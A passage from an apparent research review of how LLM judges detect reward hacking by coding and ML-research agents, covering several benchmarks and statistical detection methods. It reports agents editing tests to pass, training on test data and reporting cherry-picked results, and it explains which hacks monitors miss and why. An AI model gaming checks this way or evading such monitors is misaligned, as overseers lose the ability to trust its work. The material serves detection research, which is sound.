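Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs as fictional conversations between a user and a programming assistant, including the output of the assistant's tools. For the dishonest runs, the researchers specified one of 54 kinds of hack and asked for it to emerge gradually. For the honest runs, they asked for legitimate work that would take some effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81 per cent. Their agreement on whether a run contained a hack, measured by kappa, was 0.78.

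The judges received one, five or ten runs at a time and gave a verdict on each run. GPT-5.2 had the best detection rate, at 45 per cent on single runs and 63 per cent when it could compare several. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 percentage points from one run at a time to ten. On single runs, it never flagged an honest agent as cheating but missed most of the hacks.

The paper's introduction describes the 63 per cent as the share of hacks detected, but its methods section defines the detection rate as macro-F1, the measure that OSWorld-Pro used for single steps. A judge that guessed by tossing a coin would score about 50 on TRACE by that measure. GPT-5.2's score of 45 on single runs would then be worse than chance, which can happen when a judge rarely flags anything.

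The prompt may have made the single-run results worse. The paper's version begins "You are analyzing multiple agent trajectories to detect reward hacking outliers". If the researchers also used it for single runs, they asked the judge to find outliers among several runs but gave it only one. A prompt written for single runs might then remove some of the gain from comparison.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt for judging one item at a time and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 runs and written answers from six datasets, including TRACE. The two best models were right more than 93 per cent of the time. On TRACE and MALT, the two datasets of longer runs with tools, the four strongest of the models tested on all six datasets were 11 to 16 points less accurate than on the other four, which still implies an accuracy of roughly 70 to 85 per cent. Accuracy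 and the TRACE paper's macro-F1 are different measures, but the gap between the results suggests that judges can do better on single runs than that paper found.

### Ten runs, with one cheating or eight

Suppose ten agents each try to make a slow program pass a speed test. Nine rewrite the program, and one edits the test so that it always passes. Even a judge that knew nothing about programming could see that one agent had changed a file the others didn't.

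The judge can quantify this with the surprise measure from the first section. For each run, it estimates from the other nine how likely an agent is to edit the test, adding one to each count so that no probability is zero. For the cheating run, none of the other nine edited the test, so the edit has a probability of 1/11 and a surprise of 3.5 bits. For each honest run, eight of the other nine also left the test alone, so leaving it alone has a probability of 9/11 and a surprise of 0.3 bits. An alarm set at 2 bits flags only the cheating run.

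Now suppose eight of the ten runs edit the test. Each cheating run has seven neighbours that did the same, so its edit has a probability of 8/11 and a surprise of 0.5 bits. Each honest run has only one honest neighbour, so leaving the test alone has a probability of 2/11 and a surprise of 2.5 bits. The same alarm now flags both honest runs and misses all eight cheating ones. If all ten runs cheat in the same way, it flags none of them.

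An LLM doesn't have to rely on counts, because it has probably learned from its training text that editing a test is suspicious. Even so, the results on TRACE are consistent with the example. All the models got better at identifying the kind of hack as the share of honest runs in a group rose from 25 to 90 per cent. In a group of ten, that means going from seven or eight cheating runs to one.

However, TRACE's groups seem to mix runs of different tasks. The other runs may have helped by showing what careful work looks like in general, rather than what is normal for one task. Runs of the same task would show normal behaviour more precisely, but they are also more likely to share a fault.

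Agents can cheat in more than half of their runs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a shortcut planted in them. Two LLM judges classified an average of 57 per cent of the runs as reward hacking, and the rates for individual agents ranged from 21 to 76 per cent. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

The problem could get worse during training. If a hack earns a high reward, the agent learns to repeat it, so later groups of runs contain fewer honest ones for comparison. A developer could guard against this by comparing new runs with a fixed set that people have confirmed to be honest.

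### Which hacks judges miss

When a judge flagged a run in TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues also checked whether the judge's description matched the actual hack. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on mechanical hacks, such as weakening a test or returning the exact outputs a test expects. They scored between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that depend more on the purpose of the task, such as using leaked information, looking up the solution with a tool, or padding code with comments to make it seem better.

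The researchers read a sample of the judges' explanations and found three common reasons for missing a hack: the user in the conversation had accepted the result, the agent had been open about its shortcut, or the judge treated the hack as merely poor engineering. The judges may have been right about the last of these, because TRACE counts copied blocks of code and excessive comments as hacks, and a human reviewer might reasonably call them bad style.

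A vote among several judges would probably not fix this, because their mistakes overlap. The three best models gave the same verdict 91 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.81.

### Finding the commands that cheat

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two tasks in a benchmark called HackBench, where a judge has to find the cheating commands inside one long run by an agent doing machine-learning research. Cheating includes reporting only the best result when the task requires an average, and training a model on the test data. The median run has 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one.

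Agents cheated of their own accord in 41 of the benchmark's 169 runs. In the other 128, an LLM inserted the cheat into an existing run and changed the later outputs to match. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average precision of 70 per cent, recall of 73 per cent and F1 of 65. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower F1 of 53, mostly because it flagged too many innocent commands.

These figures may be optimistic. Every run contains a cheat, so the test can't measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent. Li and colleagues also had an LLM screen runs for natural cheats before people checked them, so the benchmark leaves out any cheat the LLM missed.

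A judge may also need evidence that the run doesn't contain. In one experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a judge received the task, the run and its outcome, but no records from the grading software. On a small sample, it was right only 36 per cent of the time. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65 per cent of the cheats and accused 62.5 per cent of the honest runs. The paper concludes that the run alone contains too little information. But random guessing would miss only about half the cheats and accuse about half the honest runs, so the runs may have misled the judge as well as giving it too little evidence.

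### Learning from labelled runs

Developers can improve a judge by training it on labelled runs. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 1,900 runs with a label for every step. They report that it located the first mistake in a run better than much larger general-purpose models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Quan and colleagues trained a detector on labelled data from several sources, leaving out each of six sources in turn. The training improved the detector's results on five of the six left-out sources.

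Labeling individual steps takes a lot of work because an expert has to read each run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a method that needs only past runs known to have failed, which a program can often collect. The method looks for signs of error in a new run and uses a model's attention patterns to trace them to a likely source.

Putting labelled runs in the prompt takes fewer resources than training, but it could bias the judge. One labelled example improved a model's estimates of a robot's progress, and a labelled hack might similarly show a judge what counts as cheating. But the models that Kwon and colleagues tested mostly imitated the past attempts in the prompt, regardless of their rewards. A judge could likewise repeat the most common verdict among its examples.

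Bayes' rule shows how large such a bias could be. Suppose the evidence in a run favours cheating by 4 to 1. If half of the labelled examples are cheats and the judge uses that as the base rate, the probability of cheating is 80 per cent. If only one example in ten is a cheat, the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the probability to 31 per cent, so the same run gets the opposite verdict. That adjustment is right if one run in ten really is a cheat, but wrong if the developer just had more honest examples available.

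A developer could test whether the judge learns what cheating looks like from the labelled examples by shuffling the labels among them while keeping the proportions the same. If the judge does just as well with the wrong labels, it isn't learning this from them. The developer could then change the proportions and have the judge assess the same runs again to see how much the most common label affects its verdicts.
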